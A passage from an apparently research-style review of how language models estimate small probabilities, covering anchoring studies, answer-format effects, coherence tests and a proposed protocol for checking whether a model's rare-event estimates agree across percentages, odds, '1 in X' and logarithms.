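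The shorter scales may have hidden the copying without preventing it. A second measure, which first converted every answer to a percentage, showed no detectable change in how often answers echoed the prompt. The result also suggests that a shorter scale is not always better. Dai and Wang's 0–20 scale has a familiar upper limit and converts easily to percentages (each step is 5%), while scales ending in 13 or 15 require harder arithmetic.

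In an earlier exploratory part of the same study, the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b solved similar problems on five scales, with an average error below half a percentage point on each. So the scale doesn't have to matter when a model can calculate the answer. A model can't calculate the probability of a reactor accident or human extinction from figures in the prompt, which leaves more room for the scale to influence its answer.

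### How experiments insert an anchor

The numbers at the ends of a scale may anchor a model's answer. Other experiments put a number in the question itself and measure how much it shifts the answer. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) uses two methods. One mentions an irrelevant number, for example by telling the model that a slot machine stopped on 114 before asking how much a pelican weighs. The other first asks for a comparison, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then asks for the number of fjords.

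A comparison question may suggest that the number it mentions is roughly right, so a model isn't necessarily wrong to move its answer towards that number. Jhang separated the effect of this suggestion from the effect of merely seeing a number by presenting identical numbers either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as figures from a reliable reference source. A model that doesn't know the answer has good reason to use the reference figure but none to use the random number. The ten reference probabilities in the extinction survey fall between these cases because they are factual but concern other risks.

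Since the first experiments on anchoring in language models, the models' answers have shifted toward numbers in their prompts. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) compared the answers that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave after high and low hints. In 151 of 162 comparisons, the answer was higher after the higher hint.

### How far the answers move

In the classic human experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations are African. Those who had first seen the number 10 gave a median answer of 25%, and those who had first seen 65 gave 45%.

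*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) put similar questions to six small open models, the largest being Llama-2-7B. The prompts gave 10 or 65 as the result of a spinner or a similar game, asked whether the true percentage was higher or lower, and then asked for an estimate. Because the question about African UN members may have appeared in the models' training data, the main analysis used five others, such as the percentage of UN members that are Asian.

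Instead of collecting written answers, Valencia-Clavijo calculated the internal probability of every possible answer from "0%" to "100%". These were rescaled to add up to 1 and combined into an average:

average answer = 0 × p₀ + 1 × p₁ + … + 100 × p₁₀₀

Here p₁₀ is the rescaled probability of writing "10%". This method can detect a shift even when the most likely answer stays the same. Moving from the low anchor to the high one raised the average answer by a median of 7.17 percentage points across the six models. The size of this shift varied greatly between models, and Llama-2-7B's answer sometimes moved in the opposite direction.

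Valencia-Clavijo warns against comparing the two figures directly, so they are not good evidence that models are about a third as susceptible as people. The 20 points come from people's answers to a single question, while the 7.17 points summarise calculated averages over several questions. The models tested are also far weaker than current ones.

The method would need changing for rare events. It considers only whole percentages, so it cannot detect a change from 0.1% to 0.01%. An average is also a poor summary near zero. If a model had a 1% chance of writing "50%", this would add half a percentage point to the average, which is 100 times a 1-in-20,000 risk.

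Huang and colleagues tested 11 models and used a measure that psychologists also apply to people. For questions with a comparison, it is:

anchoring index = (median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor has no effect, and 1 means the answers move as far as the anchors do. Studies of people typically find values of 0.4 to 0.6. The models ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.62 for the tiny Llama-3.2-1B, with GPT-4o at 0.34. Irrelevant numbers had much less effect on the stronger models. By the study's criteria, they anchored Llama-3.2-1B on 68% of questions and Qwen3-235B in reasoning mode on 5%.

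These figures may overstate anchoring somewhat. The researchers ignored the sign of the index, so an answer that moved away from the anchor also counted as anchoring. For irrelevant numbers, they measured how much the answer changed without checking whether it moved towards the anchor.

### Whether newer models resist anchors

More recent models look resistant to anchors on factual questions. Jhang used anchors 1.5 times too high and 1.5 times too low, so the high anchor was 2.25 times the low one. The index was calculated from logarithms, so it measures ratios between answers. After irrelevant numbers, the small model Qwen3-8B had an average index of 0.95, so its answers differed by a factor of about 2.15, almost as much as the anchors. For gpt-oss-120b, the index was 0.04 and the answers differed by about 3%. The answers of GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also barely changed.

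Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one lowered Qwen3-8B's index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's to 0.20, so the method evidently made one model more stable and another less stable.

Anchors may have little effect on a model simply because it has already learned the answer. Jhang's preliminary checks flagged GPT-6.1 for having learned too many of the facts in question, and the study dropped its planned anchoring tests for that model. Nobody can look up the probability of human extinction, so stable answers to factual questions are weak evidence that a model's estimate of such a risk would be stable.

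*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) found clear anchoring on questions that call for judgement. The study tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on managerial decisions from an earlier benchmark, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). In the anchoring items, the model estimates a quantity on an 11-point percentage scale, either directly or after comparing it with a given number, the anchor. All seven models' answers moved towards the anchor, by an average of 16% of the length of the scale. This average can't be compared with the anchoring index, which divides by the distance between two anchors.

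The two studies disagree about whether reasoning reduces anchoring. Huang and colleagues found the least anchoring in their two reasoning models, but those models may simply know more than the others. Kraishan made a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on and off in GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and found no reliable reduction in bias. But the reasoning was brief, averaging under 120 tokens for GPT-5.1 and at most about 620 for Claude, and the study had only five anchoring questions. A long analysis of a specific risk might still weaken an anchor.

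Kraishan also asked the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell slightly on all five questions, but the average reduction, 1.5% of the scale, was not statistically significant.

### What an anchor could do near zero

None of these experiments used tiny probabilities, so they don't show how strongly an anchor would shift answers in that range. That depends on whether answers move by a share of the distance to the anchor measured in percentage points or in factors of ten.

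Suppose a question mentions either 0.01% or 1% as an example, and switching from the lower number to the higher one raises the model's answer by a fifth of the distance between them. If that distance is measured in percentage points, the answer rises by about 0.2 points. A model that would say 0.005% after seeing 0.01% would then say about 0.2% after seeing 1%, which is 40 times as much. If the distance is measured on a logarithmic scale, the two examples are two factors of ten apart, and a fifth of that raises the answer by a factor of only about 2.5 (10^0.4).

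The format might influence which of these happens, since percentages put the anchors on a linear scale and logarithms put them two units apart. That would be another reason to expect answers to differ between formats, but it is untested. An anchoring index measured on ordinary quantities can't yet be converted into an expected error for a 1-in-20,000 risk.

### What happens inside the model

Several researchers have looked for where in a model an anchor takes effect. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine possible answers. The prompt began with an irrelevant number from a slot machine, and a control version replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same length in tokens. They tested a Qwen model and a Llama model, each in a base version trained only to continue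 text and a version its developer had further trained to follow instructions.

In all four, the anchor made the matching option more competitive with the correct one. The researchers estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to this effect. To check the estimates, they ran the model with the highest-ranked connections set as in the control version and the rest as in the anchored version. A small share of the connections recovered most of the difference between the two versions. Selecting connections also worked better than selecting whole components, which suggests that anchoring depends more on how information moves through the model than on a few "biased" parts.

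High and low anchors used closely related pathways within each model. Training on instructions left these pathways in roughly the same layers but changed which connections mattered most. Llama's pathways were concentrated in earlier layers and Qwen's in middle and later ones. Huang and colleagues had also found that anchors act early in a Llama model, but that result came from just ten questions and evidently doesn't hold for every model family.

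Valencia-Clavijo removed parts of the prompt in every possible combination to measure how much the anchor contributed to the probabilities the model assigned to its answers. In some models, the higher anchor raised the average answer and contributed more than the lower one. In GPT-Neo-125M, it often raised the average answer but contributed less. Valencia-Clavijo says the method does not identify a mechanism.

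This work shows that an irrelevant number can change a model's internal preferences before it writes anything. It covers only small models and does not examine the choice between numbers such as 1% and 0.01%.

Knowledge and confidence may separately affect how much an anchor influences a model's answer. Owusu and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them, which found that confidently wrong models can resist an anchor, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when accurate. If this holds for forecasts, anchors should most influence estimates of the speculative risks for which people have the least other evidence.

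### What "human-like" can mean

The evidence that models' errors resemble people's is stronger for the direction of the errors than for their size or cause. Most models move towards an anchor, as people do, and both favour round numbers. But the direction doesn't match for every bias. Describing the same choice as a gain or as a loss changes which option people prefer, and Kraishan found that this change in wording moved all seven models in the opposite direction. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a model will give lower estimates in the "1 in X" format just because the public did.

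The size of the anchoring effect depends heavily on the model and the question. On the anchoring index, some of the models Huang and colleagues tested fell within the human range, some fell below it, and a few were slightly above it. There is no model figure to compare with the public survey's result on how format affects estimates of rare events.

People and models may also behave similarly for different reasons. People may round to save effort or to avoid suggesting false precision, but a model could round because round numbers are common in its training text. Dai and Wang point out that people tend to give the best ratings on scales with five to seven categories, while the models they tested did best with 21. They take this to suggest that the frequency of number tokens shapes models' ratings, whereas effort and fatigue limit people's. The evidence is only indirect because the human studies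 used different tasks.

As with people's estimates of lethality, a better format can help only if the model has a stable estimate to recover. With an open model, researchers can at least compare the probabilities it assigns to "0.01%" and "1%" just before it answers.

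## What tests of equivalent questions show about models

No published experiment with language models appears to have directly compared formats on rare events, and the nearest counterpart to the public survey about extinction used a single question. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers a survey question about existential risk from AI. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than human experts give. More reasoning barely changed the estimates. This agreement doesn't show that the models would give a similar figure if the question were asked differently. The public's median was 5% in one version of the extinction question and 1 in 15 million in another, and nobody knows whether the models' estimate would be more stable.

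Researchers have compared many other pairs of questions that should get matching answers, but most concern probabilities well above 1%. These comparisons show how readily a model's answers change, but not how far a tiny probability would move. A study can also vary the prompt without varying the answer format. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes prompts designed to counter anchoring and round numbers, but both ask for a percentage between 0% and 100%.

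### Confidence as a number, a word or a decision

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to comparing formats. It measured a model's confidence in its answers in three ways. The model gave a whole number from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", or decided whether to answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If all three reflected a single level of confidence, questions that ranked high in one format should have ranked high in the others. The study set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 in advance, but found correlations of 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and decisions, and −0.07 between numbers and decisions.

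This is partly because 87% of the numerical answers were 90 or higher, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. The model's decisions about whether to answer are harder to explain this way. A model with confidence p gains p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points on average by answering, so it should answer whenever p exceeds two-thirds. Yet the model passed on 26.8% of the questions where it had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

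In the lethality experiments, people's rankings stayed largely the same when the format changed, with correlations of at least 0.56, whereas this model's rankings were hardly consistent at all. The two results aren't quite comparable, because the human figures came from group averages for causes of death that differ enormously, while the model's came from single answers clustered near 100. Still, the difference is a reason to doubt that a model will rank risks reliably across formats just because people do. The study doesn't show whether rankings of rare events are equally inconsistent.

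Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, compared the probabilities models gave in answer to yes/no and multiple-choice questions. They tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, and the open model Qwen3.8-27B. Each of the 160 items had three possible labels. For example, a statement could follow from a passage, contradict it, or do neither ("neutral"). The researchers asked about each label separately ("Is it true that the label is neutral?") and also asked which of the three applied. The probabilities for the same label differed by an average of 9.1 percentage points for Jev and 13.1 for Qwen.

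Rescaling the three yes/no probabilities so that they add up to 1 didn't remove most of that gap, and the average gaps were then 9.6 points for Jev and 8.5 for Qwen. A single correction for each item therefore can't convert one kind of answer into the other. If the same is true of percentages and odds, a user who finds that a model's odds are ten times lower on average still won't know how to adjust a particular estimate.

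The list of permitted answers can matter too. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), Qwen3-14B simulated people answering a retirement survey. Its answers were smoother when it could give any number from 0 to 100, and bunched around a few values when it had to choose from 0, 10, 20 and so on. It underestimated the average human answer in both formats. A model choosing from such a list cannot report a risk between 0% and 10%.

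### One estimate or five

*Hearsay or Fact?* compared two ways of asking for a percentage. Each prompt described an everyday situation and asked how likely a statement about it was to be true. The model gave either a single estimate or five weighted ones, which were then averaged as in the birdwatcher example. The study tested 15 set-ups, each a model with particular settings, on 120 or 240 situations.

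Asking for five estimates made extreme answers less common in all 15. The table shows the share of answers that were at most 5% or at least 95% in seven of them.

| Model | One estimate | Five estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 25.2% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 32.3% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 38.8% | 22.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.4% | 4.2% |
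| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% |

The two smallest models adjusted their answers less when they gave five estimates instead of one. When the prompt added a fact that made the statement more or less likely, Qwen3-8B's answers moved 43% less with five estimates, and OLMo-2-7B's moved 68% less. The other five set-ups in the table changed by less than 4 percentage points. The everyday situations have no known probabilities, so the study can't show whether one estimate or five comes closer to the truth.

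It also counts 5% and 0.005% as equally extreme, so a model's answer could move from 0.005% to 4% without affecting the results. There is reason to expect large movements in that range, because the average of several tiny probabilities can be far higher than the middle one. Suppose a model is unsure of the order of magnitude and gives equal weight to five estimates: 0.0001%, 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. Their average is 0.22%, about 22 times the middle estimate of 0.01%, and the largest estimate accounts for nine-tenths of that average.

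Neither figure would be a mistake. If the weights describe uncertainty about the event's probability, the average is the correct overall probability. But a model asked for one number might well give the middle estimate. Near 50% the difference rarely matters, since 40%, 50% and 60% have the same average and middle value. Near zero, two seemingly equivalent requests could produce very different answers because they call for different summaries of the same uncertainty.

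What the prompt asks for also affects the model's estimates. In a smaller experiment with two older models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, *Hearsay or Fact?* dropped the weights and asked for just five percentages. The typical spread among the five fell from 15.2 to 6.6 points in GPT-4o mini and from 22.3 to 7.9 in GPT-4.1 mini. Jhang found a related effect on Bayesian problems with correct answers, where requesting weights increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points. For any given set of five estimates, using or ignoring the weights changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the request evidently changed the estimates themselves.

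*Hearsay or Fact?* also repeated some prompts word for word. Two estimates from the same prompt differed by an average of 9.6 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 7.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 2.3 for GPT-6.1. Even 2.3 points is 460 times a 1-in-20,000 risk. The variation is probably smaller for events that a model considers very unlikely, but the study doesn't report it separately for them.

### Translating numbers into words and back

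Words such as "unlikely" also express probabilities, but they have no exact numerical equivalent. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models on 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". Each model gave a whole number from 0 to 100 for each expression, ten times. The researchers compared the results with human norms that combine 20 earlier studies.

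The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and they generally gave 0 for "impossible", 50 for "even chance" and 100 for "certain". For expressions in between, their numbers tended to be higher than people's. "Possible" averaged about 51, compared with 37 for people, and most models also gave higher numbers for "unlikely" and "improbable". Asking a model to explain its answer usually made the number more stable from one run to the next, but the numbers still tended to be higher than people's.

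A second experiment tested whether each model converted between numbers and words consistently. The researchers gave the model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase to express it. In a separate query, they gave it that phrase and asked for a number. They did this 150 times per model and averaged the absolute difference between the first number and the last.

| Model | Average round-trip error (points) |
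|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 7.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.7 |

A model that ignored the phrase and always replied "50" would have an average error of 25, and four models did worse than that. Some error is unavoidable because a model uses a limited number of phrases. If its replies contain k different numbers, the error can't fall below about 25/k. GPT-5.5 used 15 numbers, so its minimum error was 1.7 points, and more than half of its actual 4.5-point error came from using its own vocabulary inconsistently. Larger models generally did better within each family. The GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 models in the table have since been superseded. *Hearsay or Fact?* used GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but nobody seems to have repeated the round trip with either.

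The smallest starting number above zero was 1, so the experiment did not directly test rarer events. It does suggest that words would convey tiny probabilities poorly, since the list of expressions has nothing between "impossible" and "very unlikely". If a model described both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million as "extremely unlikely", neither a reader nor the model could recover the factor of 10,000 between them from that phrase.

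Odds convert exactly to probabilities, so a model that is unreliable with words may still handle odds well. The round trip also starts from a number the researchers supply, so it can detect translation errors but not whether a model has a single estimate to translate.

Some of the failures might carry over to numerical formats. When GPT-5.4 nano had to explain its answer for "impossible", it sometimes reversed the scale, and in one run it estimated 90%. Reversing the odds of a rare event would be a similar mistake, but it would be easy to spot, unlike an answer that is 50 times too high.

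### Whether answers obey the rules of probability

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability theory. Researchers can test coherence without knowing any true probabilities, because the rules dictate how answers to related questions must fit together:

- An event and its negation have probabilities that sum to 1: P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- If exactly one of several outcomes must occur, their probabilities also sum to 1.
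- If A can't happen without B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). A candidate can't be more likely to win by five points than by one.
- Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all: P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024), an early study of this kind, measured how far models' answers departed from a series of such identities. The departures resembled those found in people's judgments. When the researchers repeated a question many times, the answers varied most for events of middling probability and least for events with probabilities near 0 or 1, as people's answers do. Zhu and Griffiths suggested that both patterns might result from training models to predict the next token.

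Low variation near zero is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because the researchers measured it on the ordinary probability scale. A model that alternates between 0.01% and 1% stays within half a percentage point of its average, even though one answer is 100 times the other.

Newer models look much more coherent in some tests. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) repeated an experiment in which people had judged, shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win certain states. They asked GPT-5 the same 78 questions in 553 sessions, each time giving it the age, gender, education and home state of one of the participants. On average, the sum of a person's probabilities for Trump and Biden winning the same state differed from 1 by 0.248, compared with 0.00004 for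 GPT-5. GPT-5 answered in whole percentages, so at most about seven of its 1,659 pairs can have failed to add up to 100%.

GPT-5 did less well with combinations of events. It gave the combination a higher probability than one of the events alone in 18.8% of its judgments about two events both happening, compared with 58.5% for people. These figures cover only questions of the form "A and B", though they are sometimes quoted as general rates of incoherence. The rates for "A or B" were almost the same, at 18.7% for GPT-5 and 57.5% for people.

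The set-up may partly explain the near-perfect sums. To imitate human memory, the researchers kept the last seven questions and answers in GPT-5's prompt. Each session began with the six basic questions, covering two candidates in three states. When GPT-5 estimated Biden's chance in Ohio, any answer it had already given about Trump in Ohio was still in the prompt, and it could subtract that from 100. The researchers didn't test how much this mattered.

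The basic questions also didn't involve anything very unlikely. The least likely event was Biden winning Montana, to which GPT-5 gave about 8% on average. Even if the questions had covered rarer events, the whole-number scale would have hidden most errors about them. For example, a model that gives 1% both to an accident and to the same accident during a storm obeys the rule for combinations, even if the second is really a thousand times less likely.

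Violations are much larger when a model answers related questions separately. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a forecasting system that combined GPT-5.1 with a news search. They used 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark drawn from prediction markets and public datasets. For each question, they had another model write related ones, such as its negation, a set of alternative outcomes, and broader or narrower versions of the event. The average squared error for negations was 0.047, which corresponds to the forecasts for a question and its negation adding up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%.

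GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are similar models, so the difference probably comes more from the procedure than from the model. The forecasting system never saw its answer to the opposite question, and each new question could lead it to different news and different reasoning. A model is in a similar position when someone asks it for a percentage in one conversation and for odds in another. If both requests are in the same conversation and the answers match, the model may only be converting its first answer.

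Some of the inconsistency was random, since averaging ten runs of the forecaster reduced violations of the sum rules by 42%. Yuan and colleagues achieved a larger reduction by training a smaller model to read a group of related forecasts and the reasoning behind them, then revise the forecasts. This reduced squared errors on negations by 89%. It also made the forecasts more accurate, lowering the Brier score (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome) by 9.3%.

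Coherence alone didn't bring that improvement. A language model without the special training removed every violation of the rules but made the Brier score 4.0% worse. In a more extreme example from Li and colleagues, a model given three possible labels could answer one-third whenever it was asked if a label applied and two-thirds whenever it was asked if a label didn't apply. It would pass every test, but its answers would contain no information about any particular case.

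Li and colleagues also show that how coherent the probabilities are depends on how researchers obtain them. They used 480 pairs of opposite questions, one asking whether a label applied and the other whether it did not, so the two probabilities in each pair should sum to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, they recorded both the internal probability of the word "yes" and a probability the model stated in writing. The sums of the internal probabilities were off by 0.293 on average, mostly because they were too low. The sums of the stated probabilities were off by 0.122 and tended to be too high. Jev's average error was 0.064, about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce.

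Qwen's stated probabilities also clustered on familiar values, as other models' do. Its 960 answers used only eight distinct values, and 70% of the answers were either 0.05 or 0.95. Such clustering makes coherence easy, because a model that gives 5% for anything unlikely and 95% for its opposite always satisfies the negation rule, however rare the event is.

### How a fiftyfold error passes the tests

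Suppose an accident has a probability of 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. A model gives a probability of 0.5% when asked whether the accident will happen, and 99.99% when asked in a separate conversation whether it will *not* happen. The second answer is right, but the first is 50 times too high. The table shows how these two answers would score on measures like those in the studies above.

| Measure | Result for the pair | Comparison |
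|---|---|---|
| Distance of the sum from 100% | 0.49 percentage points | Jev's average was 6.4 points |
| Squared distance, as a probability | 0.000024 | The GPT-5.1 forecaster's average was 0.047 |
| Distance of the sum after rounding to whole percentages | 0 or 1 point | People's average in the election study was 24.8 points |
| Sum of the log-odds, with answers capped at 1% and 99% | 0 | 0 means perfect coherence |
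| Sum of the log-odds, without capping | 3.9 | Corresponds to a factor of 50 |

By most of these measures, the pair is more coherent than almost anything in the studies. The discrepancy is smaller than the 1.3 points that Jev's random variation alone would produce.

Log-odds are the natural way to detect this error. The log-odds of an event and its negation should sum to zero, but here they are −5.3 and +9.2, which sum to 3.9. Raising e to that power gives the factor of 50. Li and colleagues did calculate a log-odds version of their measure, but first they replaced every probability below 1% with 1% and every one above 99% with 99%. Without this capping, an answer of exactly 0 or 1 would have infinite log-odds. However, capping changes the example to 1% and 99%, whose log-odds cancel. Jhang capped answers at 0.5% and 99.5% before a similar calculation, which also removes the fiftyfold error.

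In the study by Li and colleagues, capping removed little information because the probabilities had hardly any finer detail. Jev gives its probabilities in steps of 0.01, and all 4,320 of its yes/no answers lay between 0.01 and 0.99. The researchers rounded Qwen's probabilities to the same steps. On a test of rare events, the same capping and rounding would remove the differences that the test was meant to find.

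The rule about nested events is no stricter. It only requires that an event's probability not rise as its definition narrows, so a model can give 1% to a pandemic that kills at least a million people, 1% to one that kills at least ten million and 1% to one that kills at least a hundred million. Probability theory doesn't specify how fast these probabilities should fall.

Errors are easier to detect in sums over many outcomes, because small errors in the same direction add up. Jev overstated the probability of a single label by 4.7 points on average. This error counted once in each negation test but three times in the sum over all three labels, which came to 1.14 instead of 1. The effect grows with the number of outcomes. If exactly one of 10,000 outcomes must occur, and a model gives each of them 0.5% when asked about it separately, the probabilities sum to 50 instead of 1.

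Suitable sets of outcomes are hard to find. A lottery with 10,000 tickets would work, but a model can calculate the chance of winning rather than estimate it. Reactor accidents and human extinction don't belong to sets of 10,000 comparable possibilities, so adding up probabilities can't replace comparing formats directly for these events.

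## How to test a model for format consistency

A direct test is to ask a model for the probabilities of the same rare events in several formats and compare the answers. Most of the effort goes into ruling out other reasons for a difference, such as random variation, arithmetic errors, or how the researcher handles an answer of zero.

### Choosing the events

The test should include some events whose probability the researcher can calculate, such as a fair coin landing heads 14 times in a row (1 in 16,384). A current model will probably calculate this too and then write the result in the format the prompt requests, so disagreement between formats would point to a problem with arithmetic or with the answer template.

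Harder events of this kind can come from invented worlds. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests how models update their beliefs in ProteinWorld, an environment with made-up protein classes, experiments and probabilities, so that a model can't know the answers from training. In its harder version, no formula gives the necessary probabilities, so they have to be approximated by simulation. A researcher could build rare events the same way and withhold code execution so that the model can't run the simulation.

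Other events should have good statistics. Causes of death are suitable because their frequencies span six orders of magnitude, as *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* notes. A model may have memorised well-known figures, such as the chance of dying from lightning, so the test should also include rarely quoted figures, such as deaths from one cause in one age group, country and year.

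The remaining events should be ones with no calculable probability or useful statistics, such as human extinction or an accident in a new type of reactor. Nobody can check these answers for accuracy, but they are the ones that format can affect most. If a model is consistent about coins and causes of death but not about these risks, the format is probably affecting its judgement and not just its arithmetic.

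### Crossing formats with examples

The extinction survey changed the format and the examples together. To separate their effects, a researcher can ask each question in four formats (percentage, odds, "1 in X" and base-10 logarithm) and pair each format with no examples, with common events such as a coin landing heads, and with rare events such as death by lightning. This makes 12 versions of each question. The table shows invented answers to four of them.

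| | Percentage | "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Rare examples | 0.01% | 1 in 10 million |

Comparing only 1% with 1 in 10 million would show a gap of five factors of ten but not explain it. In the full table, changing only the format accounts for one factor of ten, and changing only the examples accounts for two. The other two appear only when both change, which would mean that rare examples have more influence in the "1 in X" format.

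The examples should use the format requested in the prompt, so the lightning example would be 0.00033%, 299,999 to 1 against, 1 in 300,000 or −5.48. The answer template should not add another number. A prompt in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), for instance, includes a sample answer with 0.50 for both "No" and "Yes". Replacing the number with a letter would avoid this anchor. The percentage template should also explicitly allow decimals, as the one in *Hearsay or Fact?* does.

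Each answer needs a fresh conversation. Filbry and colleagues asked models related questions both in separate chats and in one shared chat. They consider the shared chat the weaker test because it only shows whether a model is coherent within one context. Jhang ran every question as an independent call, in shuffled order.

The test needs repeats because random variation alone produces gaps between formats. Suppose a model's answers to an identical prompt follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. Four single answers, one in each format, will span about one order of magnitude on average, even if the format has no effect. Averaging ten repeats in each format reduces the expected span to about a third of an order of magnitude. With 60 events, 12 versions and ten repeats, the test needs 7,200 answers, less than a quarter of the roughly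 32,000 calls in Jhang's study.

The researcher should also decide in advance how large a gap would matter. A threshold of about threefold, or half an order of magnitude, seems reasonable for risks that experts can rarely estimate to within a factor of ten.

### Separating arithmetic from judgement

People find it surprisingly hard to convert small probabilities. In *Talking about Risk, UncertaintieS of Testing IN Genetics (TRUSTING)*, a study of a training programme, only 36 of 53 health professionals correctly expressed 1 in 1,000 as a percentage. A model that made such mistakes would seem to change its estimate when it had only converted it incorrectly.

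The test therefore needs a task that involves only conversion. The researcher gives the model a probability in one format, without mentioning any event, and asks for it in another. Four formats allow 12 such conversions. Using the model's own estimates would be especially informative. If the model estimated an event's probability at 0.5% in one conversation, the researcher can ask for the base-10 logarithm of 0.5% in a new one. If the model correctly answers −2.3, an arithmetic error is unlikely to explain why it gave −5 when asked for the logarithm of the event's probability.

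Existing results suggest that models handle simple conversions reliably but that some make large errors on others. Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, generated 3,600 arithmetic problems and rewrote their quantities in equivalent forms, such as 25% as 0.25 or 2 metres as 200 centimetres. Switching between percentages and decimals changed the accuracy of five open-weight systems by at most 1.4 percentage points. But Mistral Small 4 solved only 69.9% of the problems with converted units, and 265 of its answers were off by an exact power of ten.

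A difference of a factor of exactly 10 or 100 between two formats is a reason to suspect a conversion error. It isn't proof, because a model that tends to give round numbers could estimate 1% in one conversation and 1 in 1,000 in another without making a conversion error.

Many of the apparent failures in Atta-Duncan's study came from the scoring program, which rejected correct answers written like 8.23 × 10³ because it couldn't parse the notation. This would be a serious flaw in a test of rare events, where a model may well write 5 × 10⁻⁵, because the program would discard the smallest answers and keep the larger ones. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) distinguishes between failing to follow instructions, calculating wrongly, and writing the right value in the wrong notation. Only wrong calculations should count as conversion errors.

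### Zeros, refusals and ambiguous odds

An answer of 0% has no logarithm, so it cannot be placed on a scale of factors of ten. Dropping zeros would remove a model's lowest answers and affect the formats unevenly, because a model can write 0% but cannot express zero as a finite logarithm. Filbry and colleagues instead replaced anything below one in a million with one in a million. A test that includes rarer risks needs a lower floor, and the choice of floor will affect any average of the logarithms.

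Medians avoid most of this problem, because the median of ten repeats doesn't depend on the floor if at most four are zero. The researcher should still report how many zeros each format produced. A model that often answers 0% in percentages but never gives less than 1 in a million in other formats is inconsistent, and the medians may not show it.

Models sometimes refuse to answer. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, refusal rates ranged from 0.8% for Llama 3.1 405B to 4.3% for GPT-4o. The prompt in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) forbids refusals and tells the model to fall back on the base rate (how often similar events happen). This instruction produces complete data but mixes estimates with fallback figures, and human extinction has no obvious base rate.

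It seems better to let the model decline, repeat the question once, and count the remaining refusals in each format. If a model declines the hardest questions only when asked for logarithms, the averages for logarithms and percentages will cover different events. The main comparison should therefore include only events the model answered in every format.

Jhang also checked whether missing answers could have changed the results by replacing them with the least favourable values between 0% and 100%. One of the 12 statistically significant results was no longer significant. On a logarithmic scale, this check requires a minimum value above 0%, because 0% would be infinitely far from every other answer.

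For odds, the prompt should ask for "N to 1 against", because "20,000:1" could mean odds for or against. The researcher should read every answer as the prompt specified and report separately how many would make more sense reversed. Silently reversing those answers would be editing the data to fit the expected result. A reply of "1 in 20,000" can be counted as 20,000 to 1 against, because the difference is negligible. For logarithms, the prompt should state the base, and a positive answer is invalid because it implies a probability above 1.

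### Measuring the disagreement

The simplest measure of format consistency is the spread of a model's answers in base-10 logarithms. If a model gives the same accident a probability of 0.5%, a chance of 1 in 5,000, and a base-10 logarithm of −5, the three logarithms are −2.3, −3.7 and −5, so the spread is 2.7 orders of magnitude. Researchers can calculate the spread for every event in the test without knowing the true probability, and can compare it with the spread expected from random variation.

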